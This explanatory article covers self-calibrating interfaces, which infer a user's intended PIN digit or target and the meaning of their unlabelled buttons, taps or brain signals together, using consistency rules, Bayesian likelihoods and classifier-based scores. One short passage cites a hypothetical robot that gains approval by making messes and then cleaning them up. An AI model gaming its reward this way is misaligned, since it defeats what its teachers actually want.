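# Inferring What a Person Means by Their Actions When the Action-to-Meaning Mapping Is Unknown

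## The problem of reading actions whose meaning is unknown

Self-calibration is a way for a machine to work out what a person wants while it is still learning what that person's signals mean. Most interfaces don't have to do both at once because the meanings are set before use. A keyboard has labeled keys, and a brain-computer interface, which turns recordings of brain activity into commands, normally needs a training session first. Since about 2011, a small group of researchers, mostly in robotics, has tried to do without the labels and the training session.

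In *An intriguing AI paradigm*, Grizou asks whether you could learn the rules of chess from a French speaker if you knew neither chess nor French. You could follow the explanation if you knew some French, or pick up a fair amount of French from it if you knew some chess. Engineers usually put their machines in one of these two positions by fixing one of the unknowns in advance.

Chess is harder than anything the research attempts, because a beginner has no list of the games it might be. Grizou's thesis, *Learning from unlabeled interaction frames* (2014), gives a closer analogy. You are in a maze and know the way to every exit. One exit hides a treasure, and you may open only one door. An old man who knows the right door will tell you which way to turn at each crossing, but you do not speak his language. You know the exits, the routes to them, and that he will name a direction each time,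 but not which door is right or which of his words mean left and right.

### The vocabulary, and a PIN pad to try it on

The standard example is a scheme that Roth, Richter and Freidinger (2004) proposed in *A PIN-entry method resilient against shoulder surfing* to stop criminals from stealing people's codes by watching them type at cash machines. As Kwon and Hong (2015) describe it in *Analysis and Improvement of a PIN-Entry Method*, half of the ten digits are black and half white, and the customer presses a black or white button to show which half contains a given digit of the code. The colours then change and the customer answers again. McConkey, Ayranci and colleagues (2024), in *IFTT-PIN*, rebuilt the scheme in yellow and grey, with a yellow button on the left and a grey one on the right.

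Most of the terms below follow Grizou (2022), in *Interactive introduction to self-calibrating interfaces*.

| Term | Definition | On the PIN pad | In the maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | What the person wants the machine to bring about | Entering the digit 1 | Getting you to the treasure |
| Meaning | What the person wants to tell the machine at a given moment | "My digit is yellow" | "Turn left" |
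| Action, or signal | What the person observably does to convey a meaning | A press of the left button | A word you have never heard |
| Context | The situation in which the action occurs | The colours now on the ten digits | The crossing you have reached |
| Interaction protocol | The shared rule that says which meaning a person with a given intent will convey in a given context | Give the current colour of your digit | Give the direction of the right door |
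| Action-to-meaning mapping | The rule by which one person's actions stand for meanings | Left is yellow, right is grey | Which word is "left" and which is "right" |

It is easy to run the protocol and the mapping together. The protocol takes a person from an intent to a meaning, and its output changes with the context: someone entering a 1 has to convey "yellow" on one screen and perhaps "grey" on the next. The mapping connects that meaning to a button, and it stays put while the screens change. (Robotics papers often call the intent a "task" and the meaning a "label", and keep the word "action" for the machine's own moves.)

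### Finding the digit when the buttons have colours

Suppose the person wants a 1, and the screen shows 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 in yellow. The person presses the left button. Left stands for yellow, so the machine discards the five grey digits. On the next screen, 1 and 4 are yellow while 3, 5 and 6 are grey, and a second press on the left leaves only 1 and 4. The third screen gives those two digits different colours, so the next press identifies the digit the person wants.

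That took three clicks. Someone who wanted a 3 would have pressed the right button on the second screen, leaving 3, 5 and 6 as candidates. Three digits do not split evenly, so the third click may leave two, and the person then has to click a fourth time. McConkey and colleagues therefore say that entering a four-digit PIN takes between 12 and 16 clicks.

Each click gives one of two possible answers, so three clicks can distinguish at most 2³ = 8 digits, and ten digits require log₂ 10, or about 3.32 clicks. Roth, Richter and Freidinger rounded up and always ran four rounds. Kwon and Hong proved that the fourth round is unnecessary with probability 0.6, and a count confirms this. The first two clicks sort the ten digits into groups of three, two, three and two. A third click identifies both digits of each pair and one digit of each trio, so six of the ten digits don't need a fourth round. If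 the machine stops as soon as one candidate remains, it needs 3.4 clicks on average.

In symbols, let *c*(*d*) be the colour of digit *d* on the current screen and *m*(*b*) the colour that button *b* stands for. A person who wants *d* and follows the protocol presses a button for which

*m*(*b*) = *c*(*d*).

After each press, the machine keeps the digits that satisfy this equation and discards the rest, so one mistaken press eliminates the right digit for good. Anyone who can see the screen can also apply this rule. Kwon and Hong note that an attacker with a camera recording of one successful session can easily recover the PIN by the same elimination.

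### Calibration runs the inference backwards

Without colours on the buttons, the machine no longer has *m* and cannot infer anything about the digit from a press on the left. The usual remedy is calibration, in which the machine learns the mapping before ordinary use begins.

Grizou distinguishes direct from indirect calibration. In direct calibration, the person states the mapping, for instance by painting each button yellow or grey with a digital brush. This works only because the machine can already interpret the brush. In indirect calibration, the person uses the unlabelled buttons to enter a digit that the machine has chosen. If the chosen digit is 1, the 1 is yellow, and the person presses the left button, then that button must mean yellow. The machine uses the same equation as in elimination, but solves for *m*(*b*) given *d* rather than for *d* given *m*(*b*).

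Assigning meanings to two buttons takes seconds. Brain signals are harder, because no engineer can write down which pattern of electrical activity stands for "wrong". The machine needs a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to assign meanings to signals, and a person has to produce those examples in a calibration session. In *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*, Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues worked with error-related potentials, brain responses that occur when a person judges a machine's move to be right or wrong. They report that earlier systems classified these responses with about 80% accuracy after 30 to 40 minutes of calibration. The session also needs close control, because a label is correct only if the person was pursuing the assigned goal when the signal occurred. Someone whose attention wanders produces wrong labels without anybody noticing.

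### The circle

Calibration requires a period when the person's intent is already known. Without one, the problem is circular, as *The Open Vault Challenge* (Grizou, 2019) explains. The machine must decode the person's signals to infer their intent, but training the decoder requires knowing what the person meant by those signals.

On the PIN pad, the circle leaves the machine with one equation and two unknowns, the person's digit and the button's meaning. Suppose the person presses the unmarked left button while five digits are yellow and five are grey. The press could mean that the digit is yellow or that it is grey. All ten digits fit one of these readings, so the machine can't eliminate any digit or learn anything about the button from this press alone.

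The machine can identify the digit by combining presses from several screens. Assuming the wrong digit will tend to imply that the person used the same button for both colours, which a consistent person would not do.

### What the machine still takes for granted

McConkey and colleagues list five assumptions behind the PIN pad with coloured buttons:

1. The person's intent is one of ten digits.
2. The person's meaning is either "yellow" or "grey".
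3. The person's action is a press on one of *N* buttons.
4. The machine knows the mapping from buttons to colours. Self-calibration drops this assumption.
5. The person is consistent, so that any one button expresses only one colour. Self-calibration exploits this assumption, by checking how well it holds for each digit the person might be entering.

Consistency means that each button stands for only one colour, though several buttons may stand for the same colour. A person with nine buttons can make three of them yellow and six grey. When the buttons carry printed colours, the machine has no reason to check that they are used consistently. Without printed colours, consistency is the only thing that connects one press with another. Grizou states the assumption a little more broadly: the person pursues a single goal throughout, and what each signal means doesn't change along the way.

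This list does not include the interaction protocol as a separate item, although Grizou counts it among the machine's assumptions, as a convention that people indicate the colour of the digit they want. A self-calibrating machine has to assume this protocol even though it does not assume a mapping from actions to meanings. If it did not know that people indicate the colour of their digit, the hypothesis "this person wants a 1" would not predict which colour the person means on any screen, so no series of presses could count as evidence against it.

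The robotic versions have the same requirements, stated in different terms. Grizou and colleagues give their machine a finite set of tasks that includes the one the user has in mind, and a finite set of meanings that the user and the machine both know. They also assume the unknown mapping from meanings to signals stays fixed.

### Signalling a goal and advancing it

Pressing the yellow button helps a person enter the digit 1 of a PIN only if the machine uses the press as information about which digit they want. Many other human actions make progress towards a goal without being interpreted, such as walking towards a door, which brings a person closer to it whether or not anyone is watching.

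In the setup of *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*, the machine records the state of the world, its own move, and the signal the person gave in response at each step. The next state depends on the current state and the machine's move, not on the signal, so the person can affect the world only by changing what the machine infers.

When a person acts to reach a goal, the layout of the world connects the action to the goal. If the corridor on the left leads to the door on the left, an observer with a map can infer the destination from the walk, provided the walker is reasonably competent. Only the speaker's choice connects a spoken "dog" to the meaning "correct", and "cat" would have served equally well. So with signals the unknown is the mapping, whereas with goal-directed behaviour it is the planner, the rule by which a person's goals turn into behaviour, including mistakes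 and biases. The planner is the concern of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function (a numerical description of a goal) from what a person does.

Lopes's 2011 lecture slides, *Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar distinction between direct control, as with a joystick or an exoskeleton, and indirect control through verbal commands and gestures. *A social learning formalism* (Cederborg and Oudeyer, 2014) instead treats demonstrations, eye gaze, presses on "good" and "bad" buttons, and spoken comments as a single class of partial and ambiguous evidence about what a teacher wants a learner to do.

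A robot can misread both demonstrations and button presses. Cederborg (2017), in *Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers*, imagines a teacher who eats candy in front of the television. A robot that copies the teacher, or that treats tooth damage as the goal and finds a more efficient way to cause it, has misunderstood something basic. Similar problems arise with buttons marked "good" and "bad". Cederborg cites experiments in which people routinely gave more reward for solving a problem than punishment for creating it, so a robot that maximised approval could gain by making messes and cleaning them up. This robot knows which button is which but misunderstands the protocol, meaning how people use the buttons. That failure is separate from not knowing the mapping, and labelling the buttons does not prevent it.

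### Where the idea came from

The first system in this line, described in *Simultaneous Acquisition of Task and Feedback Models* (Lopes, Cederborg and Oudeyer, 2011), was an inverse reinforcement learner that received feedback from a teacher through a noisy protocol it only partly knew. In the test scenario in Lopes's slides, a simulated robot had to find out which object to pick up and where to take it. The teacher had sixteen symbols, and the robot understood eight of them at the start. It had to learn the task, the teacher's way of giving feedback and some of the unfamiliar symbols at the same time.

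In one example from the slides, a robot makes a grasp and receives the unknown word "AgarraVer". If we assume that the teacher has a particular task in mind and gives feedback in a particular style, the word must name a grasp other than the one the robot made. A different assumption could give the same word a different meaning.

In 2013 Grizou, Lopes and Oudeyer removed the known symbols. Their robot arranged cubes while a person judged its moves aloud. Grizou explains that the person could use "dog" for correct and "cat" for incorrect just as well as "yes" and "no". The problem was harder than in 2011 because the signals were recordings of speech instead of tidy symbols, but it was easier in another respect because the robot could assume that every utterance judged its last move.

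Researchers on brain-computer interfaces were working on the same problem. Kindermans and colleagues, whose work Grizou and colleagues discuss, calibrated a brain-controlled speller during use. They relied on a regularity peculiar to that device, in which exactly one event out of six evokes the telltale brain response, and on prior information such as a model of the language. A person who judges a robot's moves does not give "correct" and "incorrect" responses in a fixed ratio, so the robotics group could not rely on the same regularity.

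The PIN pad without colours came later, as a puzzle. For an artificial intelligence conference in 2019, Grizou designed a transparent vault with food inside and offered to enter the code in public as many times as anyone asked. To get the food, participants had to work out the code from presses on unmarked buttons.

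## Ruling out goals that would make the person inconsistent

The PIN pad without colours has nine black buttons in a three-by-three grid. Before starting, the person privately decides which buttons are yellow and which are grey, for example the top row yellow and the rest grey. Each button can take either colour, which makes 2⁹ = 512 mappings. Grizou leaves out the two that give all nine buttons the same colour, because someone with only yellow buttons couldn't answer when their digit turned grey. With ten possible digits, the remaining 510 mappings make 5,100 combinations of digit and mapping. The machine has to find the right one from the presses alone.

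This takes much less work than one might expect from the number, because a guess about the digit determines what every press must have meant. If the machine assumes the person wants a 1, it can work out the colour of each pressed button from its record of the screens, as in indirect calibration, except that nobody told the person to enter a 1. The machine does the same for the other nine digits, and Grizou describes this as ten calibrations in parallel.

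The machine ends up with ten hypothetical labellings. A hypothetical labelling lists what the person's past actions would have meant if a given intent were the true one. In *The Open Vault Challenge*, Grizou describes them as separate datasets that contain the same signals with different labels. Every button keeps one colour throughout the labelling for the right digit. The machine discards a digit once its labelling has given the same button both yellow and grey, which usually happens before long if the digit is wrong.

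### The rule

Let *b*ᵢ be the button the person presses on the *i*-th screen, and *c*ᵢ(*d*) the colour of digit *d* on that screen. For each digit *d* and each button *b*, the machine collects the colours that *d* had when the person pressed *b*:

*C*(*d*, *b*) = { *c*ᵢ(*d*) : *b*ᵢ = *b* }.

Digit *d* is consistent with the presses so far if

|*C*(*d*, *b*)| ≤ 1 for every button *b*,

where the bars stand for the number of different colours in the set. A button that the person has never pressed has an empty set, so it can't count against any digit.

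The appendix to the paper by McConkey and colleagues misprints this condition in one place as "< 1". Read literally, that would reject all ten digits at the first press, because the pressed button then has one colour under each digit. The next formula has the correct sign.

In pseudocode, the whole procedure is short:

```
candidates = all ten digits
seen[d][b] = empty set, for every digit d and button b

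while more than one candidate remains:
    show a new colouring of the digits
    b = the button the person presses
    for each digit d in candidates:
        add the current colour of d to seen[d][b]
        if seen[d][b] now contains both colours:
            remove d from candidates

answer  = the remaining candidate
mapping = for each pressed button b, the colour in seen[answer][b]
```

The machine keeps ninety small sets, one for each pair of digit and button, and never lists the 510 mappings. It works out the digit and the meanings of the buttons together at the end, without interpreting individual presses along the way.

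McConkey and colleagues add that a single digit is sure to remain only in the long run, and only if the screens vary enough. Two digits would both remain for ever if they always shared a colour, or if the person deliberately chose buttons to suit both, as a later section explains.

### Five presses on a pad with four digits

A pad with only the digits 0 to 3 is small enough to follow by hand. On each screen, two digits are yellow and two are grey. The person wants a 3 and has decided that the top-left button means yellow and the middle button means grey. The last four columns give each digit's colour at the moment of the press, which is also the colour the pressed button would mean if the person wanted that digit.

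| Press | Button | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top-left | Yellow | Grey | Grey | Yellow |
| 2 | Middle | Yellow | Yellow | Grey | Grey |
| 3 | Middle | Grey: rejected | Yellow | Yellow: rejected | Grey |
| 4 | Top-left | – | Grey | – | Yellow |
| 5 | Top-left | – | Yellow: rejected | – | Yellow |

The first two presses are on different buttons, so no button can have two colours yet and all four digits remain possible. The third press is on the middle button, as the second was. Someone entering a 0 would have used that button for yellow on the second screen and grey on the third, and someone entering a 2 would have used it for grey and then yellow. Both digits are ruled out because each would give the button two colours.

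The digits 1 and 3 both remain possible, but with opposite mappings. If the person wants a 3, the top-left button is yellow and the middle one is grey. If they want a 1, the colours are reversed. Grizou shows a similar case on the full pad, where the digits 1 and 2 both remain possible after three clicks.

On the fourth screen, 1 is grey and 3 is yellow. The person presses top-left, which fits a 3 with a yellow top-left button as well as it fits a 1 with a grey one, so the press doesn't separate the two digits. It would if the buttons had printed colours. The fifth screen separates them by making both digits yellow. The person presses top-left again, so if the digit were 1, that button would have meant grey twice and yellow once. Only 3 is still consistent, so top-left must be yellow and the middle button grey.

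The right digit always has the same colour when the person presses a given button. A wrong digit therefore remains possible on that button if its colour has matched the right digit's at every press, or differed at every press. The machine can rule it out once the person has pressed the button at least once when the colours matched and at least once when they differed, so it needs to show both kinds of screen for any two candidates.

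If the colours had been printed, the first two presses in the table would have been enough, because the first would leave 0 and 3 and the second would leave only 3. The four-digit illustration in the paper by McConkey and colleagues takes eight clicks. In it, 0 and 2 are also ruled out after four clicks, and 1 is ruled out by the eighth because of a conflict on the top-left button.

### Why ten hypotheses are enough

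Discarding digits for inconsistency follows from Bayes' theorem under simple assumptions. According to the theorem, the probability of a hypothesis after some observations is proportional to its probability beforehand multiplied by the probability of those observations if the hypothesis is true.

Suppose that all ten digits are equally likely at the start, that all 512 mappings are equally likely (counting the two single-colour ones for now), and that the person never slips. A combination of digit *d* and mapping *m* fits the presses if

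*m*(*b*ᵢ) = *c*ᵢ(*d*) for every press *i*.

A combination that fails this test even once has probability zero. If all the combinations that pass predicted the presses equally well, the probability of a digit is proportional to the number of mappings that fit the presses when paired with that digit, so the machine only has to count those mappings.

An inconsistent digit is compatible with no mappings, because a button can't have two colours. If the person has pressed *k* different buttons, a consistent digit fixes the colours of those buttons and leaves the other 9 − *k* free, so it is compatible with 2⁹⁻ᵏ mappings. If the person had made the first three presses of the example on a pad with nine buttons, 1 and 3 would each be compatible with 2⁷ = 128 mappings. The number of compatible mappings depends on *k* but not on which consistent digit it is, so all the surviving digits are equally probable.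 The machine can therefore track ten digits instead of 5,100 combinations without losing information.

Leaving out the two single-colour mappings changes this very slightly. If a digit would make all the pressed buttons the same colour, it loses one mapping, so after two buttons it has 127 instead of 128. This matters only when the person has used almost the whole pad. After presses on all nine buttons, a digit that would make every one of them yellow has no valid mapping left, so an exact calculation would reject it but the simple rule would not.

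The assumption that every fitting combination predicts the presses equally well is a bigger simplification. Someone with one yellow button has to press it whenever their digit is yellow, but someone with eight can choose among them. If the person chooses at random, the combinations no longer predict the presses equally well, so the surviving digits are no longer exactly equally probable, although the same digits survive.

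The calculation is also easy because the machine can work out a factor for each button separately and multiply the factors together. For a given digit, each pressed button contributes a factor of ½ if it has had one colour, because half of all mappings give it that colour, and a factor of 0 if it has had two. The calculation is harder for brain signals, where the mapping is a statistical model with continuous parameters. Grizou and colleagues considered calculating the joint probability of the task and the mapping for these signals, but it has no closed-form solution even under convenient assumptions, so they used an approximation.

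### What it costs not to know the colours

We can work out how many extra presses the person needs because the buttons are unmarked if the machine chooses a random colouring for each screen, always with five yellow and five grey digits. Four of the nine wrong digits then have the same colour as the right one, so any particular wrong digit matches it with probability 4/9 on each screen.

If the machine knows the mapping, a wrong digit survives only by matching every time. After *n* presses, the probability of that is

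(4/9)ⁿ.

If the machine doesn't know the mapping, and all *n* presses are on one button, a wrong digit survives by matching every time or by differing every time. The probability is

(4/9)ⁿ + (5/9)ⁿ.

| Presses of one button | Survival if the colour is known | Survival if it is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

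The first press of an unmarked button never eliminates anything. After that, the unknown button lags the known one by a little more than one press. If a wrong digit matched the right one exactly half the time, the lag would be exactly one press, because 2 × (½)ⁿ = (½)ⁿ⁻¹. In effect, the person uses one press per button to tell the machine its colour. The lag is slightly longer here because, with five digits of each colour, a wrong digit differs from the right one more often than it matches. That helps a machine that knows the colours, but it also makes a wrong digit more likely to differ on every press, and a machine that doesn't know the colours can't rule out such a digit.

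When the person uses several buttons, a wrong digit remains possible only if it is consistent with the presses on every button, so the probabilities for each button are multiplied. After three presses on each of two buttons, the average number of wrong digits left is 9 × 0.259², or about 0.6. If the buttons' colours were known, it would be 9 × (4/9)⁶, or about 0.07. Two unmarked buttons need nine or ten presses in total to bring the average down that far.

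How the person divides six presses between two buttons has little effect on how many wrong digits remain. Four presses on one button and two on the other leave 0.61 wrong digits on average, and five and one leave 0.63. Using more buttons has a much larger effect. Two presses on each of three buttons leave about 1.2 wrong digits, and one press on each of six leaves all nine. Grizou describes an extreme case in which the person clicks every button once, and the machine has not eliminated any digits after nine clicks.

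So using more of the nine buttons slows a person down. People seem to notice this, since most of the 24 participants in McConkey and colleagues' study were using only two or three buttons by their last session. These averages describe a simpler machine than the one people used, because the real pad chooses its colourings to suit the presses so far rather than at random.

### When the person slips

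All of this assumes that the person never presses the wrong button. On the fifth screen of the example, where 1 and 3 are both yellow, the person might hit the middle button by mistake. Under the hypothesis that the digit is 3, the middle button has now meant grey twice and yellow once, so the machine discards 3, which is the correct digit. Under the hypothesis that the digit is 1, the middle button has meant yellow three times and the top-left button has meant grey twice, which is consistent, so the machine enters a 1.

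Some slips do less damage. If the person mistakenly presses a button they never otherwise use, the press creates no contradiction. Other slips rule out every digit, so the machine can detect that something has gone wrong and start again. McConkey and colleagues suggest adding a button that undoes the last action, which helps when the person notices the mistake.

The other remedy is to build mistakes into the probabilities. Suppose that each press has a probability *e* of being on a button of the wrong colour. For a given digit, let *y* be the number of times the person pressed a certain button while the digit was yellow, and *g* the number of times they pressed it while the digit was grey. If the button is really yellow, the *y* presses were correct and the *g* presses were slips, which has probability (1 − *e*)ʸ *e*ᵍ. If it is really grey, the roles are reversed. Both colours are equally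 likely beforehand, so the button contributes

½ [(1 − *e*)ʸ *e*ᵍ + (1 − *e*)ᵍ *e*ʸ]

to the likelihood of the digit. The machine multiplies these contributions over all the buttons, as before. It still tracks only ten hypotheses, with two counts per button in place of a set of colours. When *e* is zero, the formula gives ½ for a button with one colour and 0 for a button with two, which is the strict rule again.

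If *e* = 0.05, or one slip in twenty presses, five presses of a button that all agree contribute about 0.387. If one of the five disagrees, the contribution falls to about 0.0204, which makes the digit about 19 times less likely (the ratio of 0.95 to 0.05) but doesn't rule it out. If two disagree, the digit is about 340 times less likely than if all five agreed.

Early conflicts are weaker evidence against a goal. If the person has pressed a button only twice, once with the digit yellow and once with it grey, the goal's likelihood falls by a factor of only about 9.5, because either press could have been the mistake and the machine has to allow for both.

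With *e* = 0.05, the formula gives the digit 3 a probability of 94% after the five correct presses in the table. The digit 1 has 5%, and 0 and 2 have about half a per cent each. The strict rule had already ruled out every digit but 3 by this point, but a machine that allows for slips never reaches 100%, so someone has to decide how much confidence is enough. Grizou and colleagues, whose machine learned from a person's judgements of its moves, assumed that one judgement in ten would be wrong. Their machine settled on a task once that task's share of the likelihood passed 90% in pairwise comparisons with every other task.

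A threshold of 90% would not have prevented the mistake on the fifth screen. After that slip, the probabilities are the same as before with 1 and 3 exchanged, so the machine assigns a 94% probability to the wrong digit and would have entered a 1, as the strict rule did.

With a threshold of 95%, the machine would have shown another screen. Suppose that 1 and 3 are both yellow on the next two screens, with 0 and 2 grey, and the person correctly presses top-left both times. The first press makes 1 and 3 equally probable. The second makes 3, the right answer, ten times as probable as 1, with a probability of 83%. The strict rule could never have recovered, because it had already ruled out 3.

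Because of this protection, people who make no mistakes need extra presses. In the run without a slip, the person has to press at least once more to reach the 95% threshold. One more press on top-left, on a screen coloured like the fifth, raises the probability of a 3 to 98%.

### Later digits come faster

A PIN has four digits, and most of the effort of learning the buttons goes into the first. Once the machine has identified the first digit, that digit's labelling gives the colour of every button the person has used. McConkey and colleagues' pad then shows these colours on the buttons and leaves the unused ones black.

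For the next digit, the machine copies what it has learned about the buttons into all ten hypotheses. If it has learned that the top-left button means yellow, then the next time the person presses that button, it immediately rules out every digit that is currently grey. An ordinary pad with coloured buttons eliminates digits in the same way. Grizou therefore treats elimination as a special case of the consistency rule, in which all the hypotheses already agree about the buttons.

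Someone who keeps using the same buttons can now enter each digit in three or four presses, if the colourings divide the candidates as evenly as possible. Introducing a new button still takes about one extra press. With random colourings, three presses on a known button and three on a new one leave about 0.2 wrong digits on average, compared with 0.07 for known buttons and 0.6 for two unmarked ones.

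The version that allows for slips can carry its evidence forward in the same way, by copying the counts for the winning digit to all ten hypotheses. After three agreeing presses of top-left, that button is very likely, but not certain, to be yellow. If the next press contradicts that colour under some digit, that digit becomes about 19 times less likely. Grizou and colleagues do much the same with robot tasks. Once their machine has identified one task, it gives the labels from that task to all the hypotheses about the next one and keeps updating its model of the signals.

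An error in the first digit also affects later digits. After the slip in the example, the strict machine inferred that the person wanted a 1, that top-left was grey and that the middle button was yellow. The colours were the other way round, so it would interpret the person's next answer backwards and immediately discard the right digit. The person does get a warning, because the wrong digit appears on the screen and the two buttons light up in the wrong colours.

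## Measuring consistency when no two signals are alike

Grizou also built a version of the PIN pad with a blank square in place of the buttons. The person privately decides what each part of the square means, for example yellow for the left half and grey for the right, and answers by tapping in it. This version needs between 10 and 20 taps to find the first digit.

The rule about buttons no longer works here. People almost never tap the same point twice, so if every point counts as a button, the person has pressed each button once. Every button then has a single colour under every digit, and all ten digits stay consistent however many times the person taps. Treating the whole square as one button also fails, because that button soon has both colours even under the right digit. The useful grouping is somewhere in between, but the machine can't draw it in advance because the person chose it.

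Sketches, sounds and brain signals vary even when a person means the same thing by them. For example, two recordings of one person saying "yes" differ in pitch, length and loudness, and engineers can't specify beforehand how much the recordings can differ and still count as the same word.

In place of sameness, Grizou assumes that people use a simple map. Taps that mean yellow lie close together, taps that mean grey lie close together, and a fairly plain boundary separates them. Anyone who knew the colours of most of the taps could then predict the colours of the rest from their positions. Under the wrong digit, yellow and grey labels are mixed up across the square and position predicts little. The machine can therefore measure consistency as predictability:

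1. Make a hypothetical labelling for each possible goal, as with the buttons.
2. Train a separate classifier on each labelling.
3. Choose the goal whose labels are easiest to predict from the signals.

The machine still doesn't have to list the possible maps, of which there are now infinitely many instead of 510. *The Open Vault Challenge* points out that this problem doesn't fit the usual categories of machine learning. Supervised learning starts from correct labels and unsupervised learning from none, whereas this machine has ten sets of labels, at most one of which is entirely correct.

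### Six taps on a strip

The calculation is easier on a ten-centimetre strip than on a square. Suppose only the digits 1 and 3 are still possible. The person wants a 3 and uses the left end for yellow and the right end for grey. The table lists six taps from left to right, with the colour of each digit at the time of the tap.

| Position of the tap (cm) | Colour if the person wants a 3 | Colour if the person wants a 1 |
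|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yellow | Grey |
| 2 | Yellow | Yellow |
| 3 | Yellow | Yellow |
| 7 | Grey | Grey |
| 8 | Grey | Grey |
| 9 | Grey | Yellow |

The two labellings disagree about only two taps, at 1 and 9. If the digit is 3, a single boundary in the middle of the strip separates the colours. If it is 1, the person has used four bands: grey, yellow, grey, yellow. Most people would say at once that 3 is the better explanation. Researchers have tried several ways to turn that judgement into a number.

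### How far two bell curves overlap

*Calibration-Free BCI Based Control* (Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, 2014) uses a cursor on a grid of 25 squares. The person watches the cursor and silently judges each move right or wrong while the machine records the brain's response. For each possible target square, the machine labels the responses "correct" or "wrong" accordingly and fits one Gaussian (a bell curve, here in many dimensions) to each label. The two curves should lie well apart for the true target. They overlap for other squares because each label then contains a mixture of both kinds of response.

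They measured the overlap with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, ρ, which is 1 for identical curves and close to 0 for curves that hardly touch. It is defined as

ρ = *e*^(−*D*),

and for one-dimensional signals the distance *D* between a yellow curve with mean μ₁ and variance σ₁² and a grey curve with mean μ₂ and variance σ₂² is

*D* = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / [4(σ₁² + σ₂²)] + ½ ln[(σ₁² + σ₂²) / (2σ₁σ₂)].

The first term grows as the means move apart relative to the widths. The second is zero when the widths are equal and grows as they differ more.

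If the person on the strip wants a 3, the yellow taps have a mean of 2, the grey taps have a mean of 8, and both variances are 1. That gives *D* = 36/8 = 4.5 and ρ = 0.011. If the person wants a 1, the means are 4.67 and 5.33 and both variances are 14.3, so *D* is 0.004 and ρ is 0.996. The score of a goal is 1 − ρ, which is 0.989 for 3 and 0.004 for 1.

The score stands in for the classification rate, the share of new signals that a classifier would label correctly. Grizou and colleagues could have estimated that rate by cross-validation, which means training on part of the data and testing on the rest. They decided against it because its estimates vary widely when there are few signals and it takes more computing.

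Real brain signals overlap far more than these taps, and a single comparison may favour the right goal only slightly. The machine therefore recalculates the score after every signal and multiplies the results:

*L*(*g*) = (1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ₂) … (1 − ρₙ),

where ρᵢ is the overlap under goal *g* after *i* signals. If one of two goals keeps scoring 0.6 and the other 0.5, the first is 1.2 times ahead after one step and more than 100 times ahead after 26.

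This product can exaggerate the evidence because each factor uses all the signals up to that point. The first signal is counted again at every later step, so an accidental lead can grow without new support. Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues (2015), in *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials*, report that overconfident estimates caused the method to fail. Repeated counting is a likely cause, though the paper doesn't identify it as one.

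### Predicting each signal from all the others

In *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*, also from 2014, Grizou and colleagues did use cross-validation. The machine removes one signal, fits the two curves to the rest, and computes the probability of the removed signal given the label that the goal assigns to it. It repeats this for every signal and multiplies the probabilities.

In this simplified version for the strip, the yellow and grey curves have the same width. Each number is the height of the appropriate curve at the tap that was left out. The strip is symmetrical, so the taps pair up.

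| Taps left out | Height if the person wants a 3 | Height if the person wants a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | 0.113 | 0.015 |
| 2 and 8 | 0.345 | 0.060 |
| 3 and 7 | 0.113 | 0.079 |

The biggest difference is at the two ends. If the person wants a 1, the tap at 9 was yellow, but the other yellow taps are at 2 and 3, so the fitted curve makes a yellow tap at 9 very improbable. Multiplying all six heights gives about 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ for the digit 3 and 4.9 × 10⁻⁹ for the digit 1, which favours 3 by a factor of about 4,000.

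The full formula allows for two kinds of error:

*P*(*g*) = ∏ᵢ ∑ₖ ∑ₗ *p*(*e*ᵢ | *k*, θ₋ᵢ) · *p*(*k* | *l*, θ₋ᵢ) · *p*(*l* | context *i*, *g*).

Here *e*ᵢ is the *i*-th signal, and θ₋ᵢ is the set of curves fitted to all the other signals. The last factor is the probability that a person with goal *g* means *l* in that context. It comes from the interaction protocol and includes the 10% chance of a wrong judgement. The middle factor is the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier outputs label *k* when the goal's label is *l*. The first factor is the height of the curve for label *k* at *e*ᵢ.

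The confusion matrix accounts for the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier recovers 80% of the labels under some goal, the curve for the expected meaning gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 and the other curve gets 0.26. If the classifier does no better than chance, both curves get 0.5 and the labels contribute nothing to the prediction. A single strange signal also does less harm, because the other curve may still cover it.

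Grizou and colleagues call this product a pseudo-likelihood because it uses both earlier and later signals to predict each one. A true likelihood would predict the signals jointly, or one after another using only earlier signals.

### Why the ordinary likelihood was not enough

For buttons, the consistency rule followed directly from Bayes' theorem. The corresponding calculation for brain signals averages over all possible curves, weighted by their probability, to get the marginal likelihood of each goal. This is feasible with Gaussian curves and error-free labels. Grizou and colleagues tried it and found that it often failed to identify the right goal when the two kinds of signal overlapped.

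They explain that the result depended only on the traces of the two distributions, which measure how widely the signals spread within each label. Wrong labels widen the spread because they put both kinds of signal under one label, but the effect can be small. Suppose the signals have 34 features, as in their brain recordings, and the features are independent with equal variance. For the best possible classifier to reach 80% accuracy, the two means must be about 1.7 standard deviations apart. Mixing the two kinds in equal parts then increases the total variance by only about 2%, which is easy to miss in a few dozen noisy signals. A classifier can instead use the one direction in which the two kinds differ and ignore the variation in other directions.

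Choosing the goal and the curves that together make the data most probable has a similar problem. Reaching neighbouring squares on the grid takes nearly the same moves, so assuming either square is the goal gives the signals nearly the same labels. When the signals overlap, the fitted curves hardly differ between goals.

Iturrate and colleagues later simplified the pseudo-likelihood by dropping the confusion matrix. They kept another safeguard from the earlier paper, which was to use Student's *t* distribution instead of a Gaussian. The *t* distribution's heavier tails reflect the uncertainty of curves fitted to few signals. With Gaussians, the machine decided very quickly but was too sensitive to outliers, such as the response to a move that the person had misjudged.

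### Letting a classifier draw the boundary

For taps, sketches and sounds, Grizou (2022) used the cross-validated accuracy of a support vector machine. This classifier finds the boundary with the widest margin between two sets of points. He used a radial basis function kernel, which allows curved boundaries. The classifier also penalises convoluted boundaries, so a map with many small, isolated regions scores badly unless the data strongly support it.

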